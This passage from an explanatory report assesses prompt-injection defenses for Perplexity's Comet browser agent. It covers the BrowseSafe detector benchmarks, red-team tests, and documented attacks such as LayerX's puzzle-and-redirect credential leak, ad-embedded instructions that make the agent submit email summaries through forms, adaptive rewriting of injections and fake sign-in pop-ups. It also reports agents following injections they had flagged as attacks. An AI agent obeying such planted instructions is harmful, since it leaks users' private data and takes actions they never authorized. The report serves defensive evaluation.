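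In March 2026, Li and colleagues at Perplexity raised a different objection. Designs like CaMeL must distinguish legitimate sequences of actions from those caused by an attacker, which the researchers consider an open problem for assistants whose users can ask for almost anything. They still concluded that agents need a last layer of ordinary code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces, such as a list of permitted tools or a limit on how often an agent can make payments or delete files. Such rules are easier to build than SPIDES but less precise. For example, a rule against reading Gmail while summarizing a Reddit thread would have stopped Brave's attack, but it would also have stopped the assistant from comparing the thread with an email at the user's request.

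## How the defenses fared in later tests, November 2025 to late 2026

A month after the October statement, Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a detection classifier that anyone can download, along with the web pages it had used to train and test the classifier. The release let outsiders measure at least one of the four layers.

### BrowseSafe and the 91% figure

An assistant may read dozens or hundreds of pages during one task, so a detector has to be fast. BrowseSafe checks a page in under a second, while the assistant's main model is planning its next step. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a slower reasoning model recheck pages for which BrowseSafe's result is uncertain. New kinds of attack found this way could help train the next version.

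They built a benchmark, or standard test set, of 14,719 pages modeled on ones that a working browser agent had fetched. About half contained attacks written with the help of language models. Many pages, with or without attacks, contained harmless material that looked like an attack, such as hidden form fields.

On the 3,680 pages set aside for testing, BrowseSafe had an F1 score of 0.904. F1 combines recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

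F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe's precision was 0.978 and its recall was 0.841, so it caught 84% of the attacks and missed about 290 of the 1,835 attacked pages, or 16%. The Decoder, a technology news site, incorrectly reported a detection rate of 91% and concluded that nearly 10% of attacks got through. The 91% may come from BrowseSafe's balanced accuracy of 0.912, which averages the share of attacks caught with the share of harmless pages correctly let through.

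The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 0.863 and took 23 to 36 seconds per page, far too slow for browsing. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat BrowseSafe if trained on the same data.

Harmless text that resembles a command made detection harder. Average accuracy across more than 20 models was about 90% on pages with no such distractions and about 81% on pages with three. These averages are not BrowseSafe's own results, and the 90% figure comes from only 44 test pages.

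BrowseSafe performed well on unfamiliar websites, but its F1 score fell to 0.788 on ways of placing an injection that the researchers had left out of the training data. This is a concern because attackers can choose where to put their text. BrowseSafe also did not cover images, so it offered no protection against the faint text in screenshots that Brave had reported in October.

### Lasso's test

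The security firm Lasso tested BrowseSafe over a weekend in December 2025 (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025, *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*). The firm ran the detector on its own server, disguised malicious instructions in various standard ways and placed them in web page code. BrowseSafe marked 36% of the attempts as safe. It did worst when the instructions were encoded.

The researchers counted each of these as a successful hack, but they had deliberately tested the detector without an agent. An agent might have ignored the instructions or failed to decode them. The 36% also depends on which disguises Lasso chose, so BrowseSafe may miss a larger or smaller share of attacks on the web.

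Lasso wrote that, by Perplexity's own benchmarks, none of its attacks should have worked, but those benchmarks showed BrowseSafe missing 16% of attacks. None of the benchmarks' 11 attack types consisted of encoded instructions, so Lasso had found a gap in the benchmarks as well as in the detector.

Dror and colleagues report that in almost every case BrowseSafe also wrote text indicating that the attack had succeeded. But according to Perplexity's model card, a short technical description of the model, BrowseSafe answers only "yes" or "no". Lasso may have run it differently from how Perplexity intended, which could have affected the results.

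Lasso sells protection for AI systems, and its post recommends the kind of testing and monitoring it offers. It accused Perplexity of believing that one model could replace a full security system. Perplexity invited this criticism by promising in its announcement that developers could "immediately harden their systems" without building safeguards from scratch. Its research paper was more careful and presented the detector as one component of a larger defense. TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026) agreed with Lasso that a single model is not enough, as did Perplexity's researchers.

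### Outside assessments of Comet

The tests of BrowseSafe did not show how the whole browser behaved. In February 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* described Comet as continuing without asking for approval once a user had given it a task. The index found no published safety results for Comet and no safeguards that isolate the agent from the rest of the system.

This is hard to reconcile with the confirmations that Perplexity had promised for emails, purchases and other sensitive actions. The Index covers public information up to 31 December 2025, which is after both the October statement and the controls announced in November. But it relied on documents and demonstrations and did not test how agents behaved. It may have missed a working feature, or Comet may have asked for approval too inconsistently for the feature to be noticed. In Guardio's fake-shop test the previous August, Comet had asked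 on only some runs.

The Index does not include the Trail of Bits audit, which was published in February, after the cutoff date. Perplexity's silence about its own safety tests was common in the industry, as 25 of the 30 agents in the Index had no published internal safety results.

LayerX, the firm behind CometJacking, reported a working attack in June. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the technique, which LayerX named BioShocking after a video game whose main character accepts a false reality. A web page gave the assistant a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once the assistant had accepted these rules, the page instructed it to fetch a code from another address. That address redirected to the user's private code repository, and the assistant copied login credentials from it and sent them to the attacker.

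All six of the browsers and browser extensions that LayerX tested, including Comet, leaked the data, a harmless file made for the test. Trail of Bits had used a similar redirect in its audit before Comet's launch. LayerX recommended that browsers ask permission before an assistant reads from a logged-in account. This would go further than the confirmations Rebholz described, since his examples all involve sending, changing or buying something.

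Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that LayerX told the companies about the problem between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed it, Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, and Perplexity closed the report without making one. Neither article gives the date of LayerX's last test of Comet, so some other change may have removed the vulnerability by June.

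Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study identified another risk in assistants that, like Comet's, can both read embedded frames and type into forms. An attacker could hide instructions in an embedded advertisement, telling the assistant to summarize the surrounding page and enter the summary in a form that submits itself. If the page were the user's email, the attacker would receive private messages.

The researchers carried out this kind of attack only on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to the University of Washington, they found the right conditions for similar attacks in Comet and two other browsers. It is unknown whether Comet's defenses would have stopped one. Perplexity and OpenAI declined the researchers' report, while Google, Microsoft and Brave had what Roesner called "really good exchanges" with them. Kohlbrenner concluded, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." Microsoft,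 whose Edge browser did well in the study, funded part of the research through gifts.

### Attacks from live websites

The most detailed evidence came from BrowseSafe++, a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages that researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University released in October 2026. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a live website that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest came from the original BrowseSafe.

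Chen and colleagues kept each injection word for word but rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. They then made a second copy of the page without the injection. Comparing a detector's results on the two copies shows whether it recognizes the attack itself or only the kind of page where attacks appear.

Only 18% of the injections in the collection were meant to steal data. More were meant to make the agent take an unauthorized action or to disrupt the user's task. About 96% used explicit commands, and only about 1% were disguised in ordinary-sounding language.

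The researchers used 29,500 of the pairs to train a new text detector and a new screenshot detector, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. Training penalized a detector for misclassifying a page and for failing to score the attacked copy clearly higher than the clean copy. The text detector can read a page as HTML, as Markdown (a simpler text format) or as an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that screen readers use). The table shows results on the other 9,175 pairs, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The detection rates were calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that a detector wrongly flags.

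| Form of the page | F1 | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.29 | About 98% | 1.35% |
| Markdown | 93.26 | About 94% | 7.40% |
| Accessibility tree | 92.98 | About 92% | 5.77% |
| Screenshot | 93.32 | About 93% | 6.08% |

These are strong results for small, cheap models. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra scored an F1 of about 91 on the three text forms and wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. But it had only a written prompt, while the new detectors had trained on thousands of similar examples.

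The improvement over BrowseSafe's 0.904 is harder to judge because the test pages were different. Only about 60% of the attacks in the first test used explicit commands, which detectors generally catch more easily. The screenshot detector fills a gap that BrowseSafe left, but the benchmark's injections came from the text of web pages, so the detector's score does not measure how well it would find text that an attacker had made almost invisible, as Brave did.

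### False alarms and missing attacks

Attacks are much rarer on the web than in this test, so even the new detector's alarms would mostly be false. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 pages, of which 100 contain an injection. A detector that catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 1.35% of harmless pages, as the new one does with HTML, would raise about 98 correct alarms and 1,349 false ones, so about one alarm in 15 would be real. The 7.40% false-positive rate for Markdown would produce about 7,400 false alarms.

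Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter setting, which reduced the false-positive rate for HTML to 0.83% and barely changed F1. In the same example, the detector would still raise about 829 false alarms, each of which could block a page the user had asked the assistant to read.

The data cannot show how many attacks the deployed defenses missed, because the collection includes only injections that the agent's classifier or the text patterns picked up. Explicit commands may be so common in the collection partly because they are the easiest attacks for such filters to find. A detector could do very well on these pages and still miss many of the attacks that got past the earlier filters.

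Attackers' methods also kept changing. The researchers had recorded 481 combinations of technique, placement and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026. This increase supports Perplexity's plan to keep retraining its detectors.

### Attacks that adapt

Most of the benchmark's injections failed when the researchers tried them on AI agents. They gave seven models 1,024 tasks each in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fake files, messages and private data. The unmodified injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Users whose assistants encounter these attacks unmodified therefore face a fairly small risk on any one page.

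The researchers then tested attacks that adapted after each failure. One model examined what the agent had done, and another revised the injection's wording, format or position. The researchers reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 times per task. Attack success rates rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models.

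The stronger models resisted attacks better when the attacker wanted to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just the agent's answer. These more dangerous attacks succeeded on 7.90% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 28.52% against GPT-5.5, and at least 59% against the other models.

These results do not show how often attacks would succeed against Comet, which has several layers of defense around its model. A real attacker also can't reset a victim's browser and try 64 times. But Comet is free, so an attacker could practice on their own copy and publish only the attack that worked.

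An outside study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses in other defenses. It tested them against attacks disguised as ordinary pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. The attacker knew how each defense worked and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. One of the defenses checked each proposed action against the user's request, an approach Brave had recommended for Comet.

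### Recognizing an attack and still obeying it

Chen and colleagues measured how often models follow injections they can detect. They asked 15 models to classify attacked pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test.

This supports Perplexity's decision to use a separate detector instead of relying on the assistant to protect itself. But the figure probably overstates how often models recognized the injections they obeyed, because some models flagged almost everything. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, flagged 69% of the clean pages in the same format. The task instructions also told the models not to pause for confirmation, which removed a protection that Comet is supposed to have. And the researchers counted partial obedience as following an injection, whereas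 an attack in the sandbox counted only if it achieved its whole goal.

The setup closest to Comet's design is in an appendix. The researchers placed the new text detector in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the more vulnerable models. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page and continued with the task.

| Result | Agent alone | Agent with detector |
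|---|---|---|
| Original injections that succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attacks that succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attacks that succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Attacks that changed something, within 64 attempts | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but a persistent attacker could usually find a version that got through. The detector also lowered the agent's success rate on harmless tasks by about seven percentage points, which is a large loss for a modest improvement against persistent attackers. The tradeoff is better against attackers who post one injection and leave it unchanged, although most of those attacks failed without the detector too.

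Chen and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with a stronger model, such as Sonnet 5, or with user confirmation. Confirmation could matter a great deal, because users may have no other sign that something is wrong. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector, the agent also completed the user's task.
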